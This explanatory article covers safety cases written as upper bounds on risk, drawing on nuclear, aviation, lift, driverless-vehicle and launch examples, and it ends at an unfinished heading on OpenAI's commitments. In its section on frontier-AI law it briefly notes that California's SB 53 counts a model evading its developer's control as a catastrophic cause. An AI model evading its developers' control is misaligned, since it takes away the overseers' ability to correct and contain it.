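# Safety cases as upper bounds on risk: combining probability and severity

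## What a safety case claims, and why it claims a bound

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer checks it, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmaking, healthcare and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links the spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules did not lead firms to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Anthropic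 and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their policies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

The main claim of a safety case may be a verbal grade, a comparison with an older system, or a number. If it is a number, it is usually an upper bound, meaning that the risk is at most that much. The reason for claiming a bound lies mostly in what evidence can show, though a claim of zero risk would sound better and a best guess would be more informative.

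### Claim, argument, evidence

Many current definitions of a safety case go back to a British military standard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Defence Standard 00-056, defines a safety case as a structured argument and a supporting body of evidence, which together must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Because the case is limited to a given environment, a safety case for flying a drone over an empty firing range does not cover flying the same drone over a town.

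A passenger lift is enough to show the parts:

- Claim: the lift does not move while its doors are open.
- Argument: the motor draws power only through a switch that the closed doors press shut, so opening the doors cuts the power.
- Evidence: the wiring diagram, an inspection of the installed switch, and 500 attempts to start the lift with its doors open, none of which moved it.

A full safety case combines many such steps. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a structure in which evidence supports small claims, which support larger ones, up to a single top claim. Buhl and colleagues add that the top claim must be about an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available methods" doesn't qualify because it describes a process, and a system can go through a good process and still be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues also put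 the burden of proof on the developer by starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

The argument is the part that writers most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues found this omission in a safety case template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which linked the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" to evidence with no argument between them. Without its middle line, the argument, the lift example would give readers a diagram and 500 attempts but no reason to expect the 501st to go the same way.

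*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, covers evidence from historical records, analysis, tests and judgement. The ministry wants a mixture of these so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. It also requires contractors to do engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence.

### Harm, severity, scenario and risk

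Harm means injury, death, damage or loss, measured in a stated unit such as deaths. Severity is how much harm follows if a given event happens. A scenario is one route from a cause, through an event, to harm. For example, a worn switch sticks, the lift moves off with its doors open, and a passenger falls.

Risk is probability combined with severity. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that draft standards, defines it in nearly those words but does not specify how to combine the two. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret this in the usual way, as multiplication. Adding the products for all scenarios gives the expected harm, which is the average harm over a stated period. ISO/IEC divide the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the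 lift, these are how often someone stands at the open doors, how often the lift moves when it should not, and how often the passenger steps back in time.

Standards differ on what counts as harm. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) compare ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, with UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles as whole systems. The table adds the ISO/IEC guide and an older issue of the British standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007).

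| Standard | What counts as harm | What "safe" or "safety" means |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 2014 | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable |
| Ministry of Defence, 2007 | Death, injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | Risk is tolerable or lower, and as low as reasonably practicable; fixed safety rules are met |
| ISO 26262 | Physical injury or damage to persons | Absence of unreasonable risk |
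| UL 4600 | Any substantive loss, including property, animals and the environment | Acceptable remaining risk, as the safety case defines it |

This choice determines which events the sum includes. Koopman and Widen describe driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped when they met situations they could not handle. Stopping lowered the risk of a crash, but it also blocked fire engines and ambulances, and the city's fire department eventually reported 74 cases of interference. Nobody showed that any of these cases harmed a particular person. Delays to emergency crews plainly put people at risk, but a safety case that counted only injuries from malfunctioning vehicles could leave these cases out, because a taxi that stops by design has not malfunctioned.

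### Why "safe" leaves room for risk

None of the definitions in the table equates safety with the absence of risk. ISO/IEC (1990) already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 guide explains that every product contains hazards, so some risk remains after designers have done what they can. How much is tolerable depends on a society's values, on cost and on what is technically achievable. Because the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, ISO/IEC advise committees to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

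On this definition, calling a system safe means claiming that its risk is at or below a limit that someone has judged acceptable. The writer of a safety case therefore does not have to find the exact risk, only to show an upper bound on it that is no higher than the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assurance, the process of justifying confidence in a system, needs a rationally justified claim that failures stay within some bound, such as no more than one in a million uses. They note that where severity is fixed, a bound on the frequency of failures is also a bound on risk.

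Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a claim might look like for a frontier AI system. In their example, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 1 in 10 million a year. Even the strict requirement for airliners, that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the whole working life of an aircraft type, is still a bound, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at about one in a billion flying hours.

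### What evidence can rule out

The 500 failed attempts to start the lift do not show that it never moves with its doors open. Suppose the switch sticks at random, once in every 1,000 openings on average. A lift with that fault would still pass all 500 trials about six times in ten (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). A longer run without failures would make a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 harder to believe, but it would lower the upper bound on the fault rate without bringing it to zero, because some smaller rate would always remain compatible with the results.

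A proof about a design applies to a real system only if the system matches the design. An engineer can prove from the wiring diagram that the motor gets no current when the switch is open, and further trials would not make the proof more certain. But if a mechanic bridges the switch during a repair and forgets to remove the wire, the circuit no longer matches the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about automated reasoning software. Some programs can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, but whether the conclusion is true of the world depends on the premises people chose. They also observe that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions between parts that all work as specified, citing the Boeing 737 accidents involving the MCAS flight-control software as one example. Proving that each part meets its specification would not prevent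 such failures.

Some scenarios are impossible, and a safety case should rule them out when it can. For example, a lift that serves two floors cannot drop anyone from the tenth. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) describes a more serious case in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set off an unstoppable reaction in the atmosphere. Konopinski and colleagues argued from well-established physics that such a reaction was not to be expected. Arthur Compton, however, apparently told an interviewer that he would have called off the tests if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in the analysis that would yield such a figure, so in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical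 work. Bethe replied through an intermediary that he thought Compton had made the number up. He said the analysis was definitive and supported no statement about probabilities, because no plausible circumstances would produce the conditions for ignition.

If Bethe was right, the invented probability made a strong argument look weaker than it was. But the physical argument still depended on its premises. Konopinski and colleagues mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they recommended further work. An argument that a scenario is impossible is only as strong as its premises, and it doesn't rule out other scenarios, such as the two-floor lift crushing a hand.

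Engineers try to create impossibilities of this sort on purpose. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 issue puts "eliminate the hazard" first in its order of remedies, ahead of engineered safeguards and measures that rely on people. ISO/IEC also put design first, on the grounds that even good guards fail or get bypassed and that users may ignore instructions. The scenarios that remain after elimination can still happen, so a safety case can honestly claim only a bound on their risk.

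### Estimates, bounds and Kent's test

An estimate is the best guess at a quantity and may be too high or too low. An upper bound is a value that the true quantity does not exceed, as far as the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of a fatal lift accident this year. The bound holds whether the true chance is 1 in 1,200, 1 in a million, or zero. Because the true risk may be far below the bound, bounds are a poor way to rank systems. A lift with a bound of 1 in 100 may be safer than one with a bound of 1 in 1,000 if the second lift's bound is lower only because it has had more testing.

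Unlike an estimate, a bound is still true when it is far too high, though the owner may be refused an approval that the lift deserved. If the bound is too low, it is false, and people may get hurt relying on it. Writers of safety cases therefore lean towards pessimistic assumptions when they derive bounds, but the same pessimism would be a fault in an estimate.

Kent drew the distinction while examining reports on the safety of a particle collider. The reports based their bounds on the absence of something that observers should have seen if the risk were larger. Kent pointed out that this reasoning is consistent with a true risk of zero, but that does not justify treating the risk as zero, or as comfortably below the bound. To test whether a bound is reassuring enough, Kent supposes that the risk equals it. If we would not proceed knowing that, the bound alone does not justify going ahead.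 For example, a landlord who would close a lift known to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone this year should not be reassured by an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

The test is strict, and it will sometimes delay a harmless system whose owner has little evidence. The true risk may be lower than the bound, but the owner needs a further reason to think so, and that reason belongs in the safety case, where a reviewer can examine it. Kent says a bound that fails the test might still contribute to a good case when combined with other arguments, such as a theoretical reason for thinking the accident impossible. He warns that the bound and the other arguments may share assumptions, in which case a single mistake could undermine them all.

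### Two meanings of confidence

In the claim "at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence", the 1 in 1,000 is about the lift, and the 95% is about how strongly the evidence supports the bound. People use the 95% in two senses.

In the Bayesian sense, confidence is a degree of belief. Someone who is 95% confident in the bound thinks, given everything they know, that there is a 5% chance it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word this way when they treat 95% confidence in an assurance process as a 5% chance that the system contains faults. Two people who start with different views of the lift can look at the same tests and still differ in their confidence.

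Confidence in the statistical sense describes the method that produced the bound. A 95% method, used on many different lifts, gives bounds that hold at least 95% of the time. This is not the probability that the bound on this particular lift is true. If the maker of the door switch recalled the whole batch the day after the tests, the same calculation on the same test results would still give 95%, but anyone who had heard about the recall should believe the bound less.

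### An invented example

An imaginary AI system proposes insulin doses for patients in a few named hospitals. It makes 200,000 proposals a year, and a nurse confirms each dose before the patient receives it. The harm is death, and the hospitals have set a limit of 0.05 expected deaths a year. In the most obvious scenario, the system proposes a dangerous dose, the nurse misses the error, and the patient dies. None of these steps has zero probability, because the software will sometimes be wrong, nurses get tired, and a large overdose of insulin can kill. The safety case therefore claims an upper bound for each step and for the overall risk, and the claim holds only for these hospitals, with a nurse confirming every dose. If the overall bound equalled the limit, the hospitals would apply Kent's test by deciding whether they would switch the system on knowing that it would kill, on average,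 one patient every twenty years.

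## Stating exactly what is bounded

If a company that runs driverless taxis claims that "the risk of death is at most 1 in 10 million", nobody can check the claim unless the company also states whose death it means and whether the figure is per trip, per hour or per year. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warn that top-level claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are too vague, or too far from the evidence, for anyone to support or refute directly. To make its claim checkable, the taxi company has to specify the system and its version, the permitted use and environment, the people exposed, the unit of harm, the amount of use, the period, and its confidence in the bound.

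### What each part does

If the company doesn't name a software version, it can test one version and run another. Ten million hours of safe driving with last year's software are weak evidence about new software that brakes differently. The European Commission's rules for approving automated driving systems therefore require the approval certificate to identify the software, and the vehicle's records must show which version was running at each collision or other logged event. A manufacturer that changes a sensor or its position on the car must notify the approval authority and undergo further assessment.

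The permitted use and environment determine what the evidence has to cover. Bloomfield and colleagues considered, for example, a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass but not through marsh or minefields. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) advises treating anything missing from a manufacturer's description of the operating environment as outside it, so a claim does not cover snow if the description omits it. Without a description, the taxi company could use a year of driving in a dry suburb to support a claim about icy mountain roads.

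A written limit against driving in snow still has to be enforced. Koopman and Widen point out that safety engineers often left enforcement to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless taxi has to refuse the trip itself, or do something acceptably safe if snow starts halfway. Koopman and Widen want the definition of "safe" to include enforcing the limits, and they cite a driving automation system that was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one. They trace the system's eventual recall to weak enforcement of both its operating limits and the human driver's attention to the road.

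If a claim doesn't specify whose risk it bounds, the company can choose those people later. A company that counts only passengers could lower its figure by buying heavier cars, which protect the people inside but may do more harm to pedestrians. The European rules cover both occupants and other road users. Even when a claim covers everyone, an average can hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with an unusually high number of emergency calls.

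US rules for rocket launches deal with this by setting two kinds of limit. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a launch may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, and the chance that it injures or kills any one member of the public may be at most 1 in a million. (People working at neighbouring launch operations have looser limits, and aircraft have a separate one.) Suppose a launch endangers only one farmer, who has a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a casualty. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the collective limit, but the farmer's risk is 50 times the individual limit.

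The JRC lists fatality rate, injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as possible units of harm. Collisions are common enough to count quickly, but counting them gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a fatal crash. Counting deaths requires a rule for how long after an accident a death still counts, since someone may die in hospital three weeks later. The launch rules count casualties from debris, toxic release and blast, and leave the regulator to decide how to treat other hazards case by case. If a safety case specified only "risk of harm", its writer could make all these choices after seeing the results.

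The period matters because small yearly risks add up. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year becomes a chance of about 3% over thirty years. Without a period, "1 in 1,000" could mean the risk per year or the risk over thirty years, and a machine that meets the second bound is about thirty times safer. The claim should also state when the period starts and ends. For an orbital launch, for example, the American criteria apply from liftoff until the vehicle enters orbit.

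The same evidence supports different bounds at different levels of confidence. The lift that passed 500 trials without moving supports a bound of about 1 in 170 per opening at 95% statistical confidence, but about 1 in 720 at 50%. A maker who leaves out the confidence level can print 1 in 720 and let readers assume 95% confidence.

### Converting between hours, vehicles and years

The European rules offer an indicative figure for new automated vehicles of 1 in 10 million deaths per hour of operation. To find out what this allows, multiply it by the amount of use. For a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driven 3,000 hours a year:

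- 10,000 vehicles × 3,000 hours = 30 million hours a year
- 30 million hours × 1 death per 10 million hours = 3 expected deaths a year

The 3 is an average number of deaths per year, not a probability. If the deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly at the limit would have no deaths in about one year in twenty, and six or more in about one year in twelve. The textbook chapter *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* distinguishes the risk to an individual, which always lies between zero and one, from the collective risk to a group, often expressed as an average number of people harmed. Multiplying a rate by the amount of use gives a collective risk, which can be any size.

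Converting hours to distance requires a speed. At an average of 25 km/h, one death per 10 million hours is one per 250 million kilometres. At 100 km/h, it is one per billion kilometres. A slow city shuttle and a fast motorway truck can therefore both just meet the same hourly limit while the shuttle kills four times as many people per kilometre. The limit also has to specify which hours count. Otherwise, a company could lower its hourly rate without preventing any crashes by leaving the driving system switched on in parked cars.

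Two figures in the same units can still measure different things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists an airliner limit of one in a billion per flight-hour alongside a British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, the nuclear limit is about 1 in 88 million per hour, roughly eleven times looser than the aviation limit. But the aviation limit applies to failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, while the nuclear limit applies to the risk of death, so the ratio does not establish that an hour of flight is safer than an hour of plant operation.

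A bound per hour, per trip or per launch also lets total harm grow with use. If the taxi fleet grows to 100,000 vehicles, the same European figure allows 30 expected deaths a year, although no trip has become more dangerous. Under the American launch limits, ten launches a year may cause up to 0.001 expected casualties among the public, and a thousand launches up to 0.1. Someone who lives beside a site with 100 launches a year could face a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000 even if every launch met the individual limit of 1 in a million.

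A bound on risk per use is still useful, for example to a passenger deciding whether to take one taxi trip. A regulator responsible for a city needs a bound on the total risk, which can be derived from a bound per use only if the claim also caps the amount of use.

### Three forms of claim

A safety case can bound the probability of any harm above a severity threshold, as in Buhl and colleagues' example of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The insulin claim instead bounds expected harm over a period. A safety case can also bound added risk, which is the harm with the system minus the harm there would be without it.

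A hypothetical city tests new driverless services against three limits, one of each form. The chance of an accident that kills ten or more people must be at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Expected deaths must be at most 1 a year. Expected deaths must also be no higher than they would be with the transport its passengers would otherwise use. All the figures below are invented.

| Service | Deaths with the service | Expected deaths without it | Ten or more killed | Expected deaths | Added deaths |
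|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis | 5 a year on average, one at a time | 8 a year | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Coaches | 1 in 100 chance a year of a crash that kills 40 | 0.6 a year | Fail | Pass (0.4) | Pass |
| Shuttles | 0.5 a year on average, one at a time | 0.1 a year | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The taxis pass the severity test because none of their crashes kills ten people, and they would still pass if they killed 500 people a year one at a time. The test would also treat a crash that killed 40 people the same as a disaster that killed 4,000, because both are over the ten-death threshold.

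The coaches pass on expected deaths because the average spreads the deaths from a rare disaster over many years. With an expected 0.4 deaths a year, the city would face a long run of years with no deaths and then, perhaps, one with 40, rather than two deaths every five years. The American launch rules add a separate check for this. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that would cause 0.05 casualties on average if it happened. Its expected casualties are 0.00005, which is within the collective limit. But the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains that the operator must also protect areas outside its control against rare, severe accidents. One way is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. This rocket exceeds that limit by a factor of 50, however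 unlikely the failure, so the operator would have to be able to abort the flight or demonstrate enough reliability to satisfy the regulator.

The shuttles fail only on added deaths, because they draw passengers from a safer tram. Koopman and Widen raise the same worry about real driverless taxis. Even if the taxis were as safe as human drivers, they could increase total deaths by drawing people away from mass transit, which is far safer than driving.

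An added-risk claim depends on what the writer compares the system with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers of frontier AI variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. If the baseline moves, risk can rise steadily without being noticed. For example, if each new model may add up to 10% to the risk of its predecessor, ten releases can multiply the original risk by 2.6 without any of them failing the test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that comparing models with competitors' models may amplify it.

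A fixed baseline prevents the drift, but it has to be fair. The Commission turned a comparison into a fixed number when it based the European figure of 1 in 10 million per hour on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The JRC notes that these data do not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform. Under the regulation, manufacturers should consider that performance where they have the data. The JRC also warns that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe crashes, which makes comparisons least reliable for those crashes.

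Total risk can also mislead. If the city refuses the taxis for causing 5 deaths a year, it keeps a service that causes 8. The safety case should therefore give both totals, because the difference alone, 3 fewer deaths a year, would hide the 5 that the new service still causes.

### Where the system ends

"The system" may mean the software alone or include the people and equipment around it. A driverless taxi, for example, may need a remote operator, a mobile phone network and a map. Koopman and Widen report a mass stranding of driverless taxis that was attributed to a nearby concert overloading the phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the taxis stopped. A claim about the vehicles alone could remain true throughout such an event, because it could happen without any fault in the vehicles.

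The European approval certificate covers remote operators and any outside infrastructure that the vehicle needs, and the manufacturer's test scenarios must include failures of remote capabilities that the driving system depends on. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) amended the rules to require the manufacturer's safety management arrangements to cover other organisations involved in developing, making or deploying the system, including relevant suppliers and service providers. The manufacturer therefore cannot leave a fault out of these arrangements merely because another organisation supplied the part.

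If a safety case relies on a person to catch errors, the bound should also include that person's mistakes. A bound that holds only "provided that the driver pays attention" leaves out the crashes in which the driver did not. Koopman and Widen write that the manufacturer of one driving automation system says it designed the system on the understanding that drivers would avoid situations such as a heavy truck crossing the road ahead. Crashes in such situations have continued, some of them fatal.

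Misuse is harder to settle, because nobody can list every way to abuse a product. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but they find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer can still exclude some misuse from a numerical claim if it says so openly. For example, it may have no basis for putting a number on deliberate attacks by a foreign government. Readers must not mistake the resulting figure for the total risk of releasing the product.

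When one product is built on another, it can be unclear whose claim covers the harm. For example, one firm may adapt another firm's AI model and sell it to hospitals, which connect it to their own records. According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility where the parts meet, and this creates blind spots. The total risk can also be missing from every safety case. If 50 firms each build a product on the same model and each truthfully claims at most 0.02 expected deaths a year, together they may cause as many as 1 expected death a year, but no single safety case includes that total. Only the model's developer is in a position to add up the risks, and it can do so only if its claim includes products that other firms make.

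### The insulin claim, written out

With its missing parts filled in, the claim for the imaginary insulin system might read:

> From 1 January to 31 December, version 3.2 of the dosing system proposes at most 200,000 insulin doses for inpatients in the hospitals named in the annex, and a nurse confirms every dose before the patient receives it. Under these conditions, the system causes at most 0.05 expected deaths among those patients. This includes deaths that result from a nurse missing a wrong dose or from foreseeable misuse by staff. It excludes deaths from deliberate attacks on the software. We put the chance that the bound is too low at no more than 5%.

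This is a claim about total risk. Doctors also prescribe dangerous doses, and the system may prevent some of the resulting deaths, but the hospitals have not subtracted those prevented deaths.

Suppose an editor replaces "at most 0.05 expected deaths, over at most 200,000 proposals" with "at most 1 expected death per 4 million proposals". The two claims are equivalent at the present level of use, since 200,000 divided by 4 million is 0.05. The hospitals then extend the system from a few wards to all of them, and proposals rise to 2 million a year. The edited claim permits 0.5 expected deaths a year, ten times the original limit, without requiring anyone to reopen the safety case.

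A different editor keeps the yearly total but deletes "with a nurse confirming every dose", assuming that everyone knows about the nurses. Two years later a short-staffed ward connects the system directly to its insulin pumps, and the other wards do the same. The safety case allowed for up to 1 dangerous proposal in 10,000, or 20 a year, and relied on nurses to miss at most one of them. Without the nurses, all 20 could reach patients. At 0.02 deaths per dangerous dose, that makes 0.4 expected deaths a year, eight times the limit. The ward could not tell from the edited claim that it had left the permitted use.

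## Setting the limit the bound must meet

The hospital set its limit for the insulin system at 0.05 expected deaths a year. A hospital that wanted an easy approval could have chosen 0.5, and a more cautious one could have chosen 0.005. A limit is a decision about how much harm to accept, so measuring how much harm the system does can't show which figure is right. Regulators and engineers make that decision in four main ways, and most industries mix them. They fix an absolute figure, compare the system with what it replaces, require the owner to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or weigh the risk against the benefit.

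### Fixed figures

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, published well-known thresholds for the risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE would tolerate a risk of at most roughly 1 in 1,000 a year for any large group of workers over much of their working lives. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group.

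A fixed numerical limit gives designers a target before they start, and it is the same for every applicant. A limit on individual risk also protects people whose high risk would be hidden in an average, such as the one farmer living beside a launch site.

Any particular limit is hard to justify. HSE's tenfold gap between workers and the public reflects a moral judgement that workers, who are paid and have some choice, may be exposed to more risk. European railway engineers have a method called minimum endogenous mortality, which looks more objective but also depends on a judgement, because the fraction it uses can't be derived from mortality tables. They start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allow a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

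A fixed limit can also block an improvement. For example, the imaginary city's limit of 1 expected death a year kept out the safer taxis.

### Comparison with what exists

French railways have a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. A rule like this would allow the taxis. The regulator also wouldn't have to defend a number of acceptable deaths, since people already live with the existing level of risk.

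The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a broader comparison in its 1986 safety goals. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of accidental death from all other causes. If about 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year.

Comparison works badly when the existing system is poor or when nothing comparable exists. The baseline can also drift, as in the earlier example of ten successive AI releases. Competitors create a similar problem even when nobody's model changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models, the blogger thezvi approves of the company covering both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. To see why the absolute figure is needed, suppose five developers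 sell models that are equally useful to someone building a weapon. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change little, so all five pass a test of marginal risk, however large the total risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires the owner of a system to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

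Suppose a door sensor for a lift costs £30,000 and lasts ten years. Without it, the lift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone each year, and the sensor would remove that risk:

- Deaths prevented: 10 years × 0.001 = 0.01
- Value of preventing them, at £2 million per death: £20,000

The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs 1.5 times what it is worth. Under ALARP the owner would probably still have to fit it, since 1.5 times is hardly a gross disproportion. The owner could refuse if the sensor cost £2 million.

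ALARP requires owners to keep looking for improvements after a system has met a fixed limit, and it becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper. By itself, it sets no upper limit on risk, so a bus company could take every affordable precaution and still kill a passenger each month. HSE therefore combines ALARP with a fixed limit. It would normally refuse an activity above the limit whatever the benefit, and below the limit the owner must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

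Another weakness is that the owner usually draws up the list of possible precautions and estimates their cost. For frontier AI, the harm a precaution would prevent is even harder to estimate than its cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. To judge whether monitoring that added 40% would be grossly disproportionate, OpenAI would need to know roughly how much harm the extra monitoring would prevent.

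### Weighing risk against benefit

Doctors accept a cancer drug that kills 1 patient in 100 if the cancer would otherwise kill most of them, but nobody would accept that death rate from a headache tablet. A single limit for all drugs would either ban the cancer drug or permit a headache tablet that is just as deadly, so medicines regulators weigh each drug's risks against its benefits.

A cancer patient bears the risk of treatment, receives the benefit and can refuse it. If an AI model helps a chemist in one country find a medicine and a terrorist in another make a poison, the terrorist's victims may get nothing from the medicine. Adding the two outcomes together would hide this. A company selling a model also has a reason to overestimate its benefits. According to thezvi's outline, Anthropic's August report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier of AI.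 Those benefits may be real, but Anthropic is then estimating both the risks and the benefits of a product it sells.

### Why the industry figures do not line up

The table gives figures from four bodies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, set its figures in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which gives a level that new plants should at least meet and a stricter objective. The aviation figure comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades safety functions, such as an emergency shut-off, into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

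| Body | Figure | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 1 in 1,000 a year | Death of a worker, from work |
| HSE | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of a member of the public |
| HSE | 1 in 5,000 a year | One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more |
| ONR | 1 in 10,000 a year; objective 1 in a million | Death of a person off the site, from accidents there |
| ONR | 1 in 100,000 a year; objective 1 in 10 million | Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more |
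| EASA | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each failure condition that would kill several people, usually with loss of the aircraft |
| IEC 61508, used at most once a year | SIL 1: 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 per demand; SIL 4: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Dangerous failure of one safety function when needed |
| IEC 61508, used more often or continuously | SIL 1: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million per hour; SIL 4: 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Dangerous failure of one safety function |

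Each SIL between the first and the fourth is ten times stricter than the one before.

EASA's figure looks 100,000 times stricter than ONR's 1 in 10,000. But EASA's figure covers one hour and one failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and an airliner has many. Aviation regulators have traditionally assumed about 100. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, if every condition just met the limit and every such failure killed the crew:

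- 100 conditions × 1 in a billion = 1 in 10 million per flight hour
- 800 hours × 1 in 10 million = about 1 in 12,500 a year

The pilot's yearly risk is therefore close to what ONR would tolerate for someone living beside a reactor. This comparison is rough, because the aviation figure leaves out crashes caused by pilot error alone.

IEC 61508 does not limit deaths. Under SIL 2, an emergency valve may fail once in every 200 demands. If the plant needs the valve once a year, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 200 years, but if it needs the valve only once in ten years, that becomes about once in 2,000 years. To estimate deaths, an engineer must also know how often people are nearby and how many would survive.

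The figures also serve different purposes. HSE's ceilings help officials decide whether to allow an activity, ONR's objective marks the point below which its inspectors would not normally press for further improvements, and a SIL is a requirement for the designer of one function. EASA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, similarly combined firm guarantees against certain events with probabilities for the rest. An AI developer who copied only aviation's "one in a billion" figure would leave out the single-failure rule, and would still need a huge amount of testing to show that the figure was met.

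### What the law requires of frontier AI

The laws on frontier AI specify how severe an incident must be to count as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce such risks, but they choose the limit themselves.

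New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The version it passed set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments moved the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

HSE's table entry for major accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it specifies a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. "Material" has no agreed frequency. If one developer reads it as 1 in 100 a year and another as 1 in 100,000, the first counts the risk of an event that would kill 1,000 people as material at 10 expected deaths a year, and the second at 0.01. Both laws can also miss any number of smaller incidents, as the city's ten-death test can.

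The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, goes further on procedure. Developers who sign it must decide in advance how they will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, and they must allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, but the code does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

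### What OpenAI commits to

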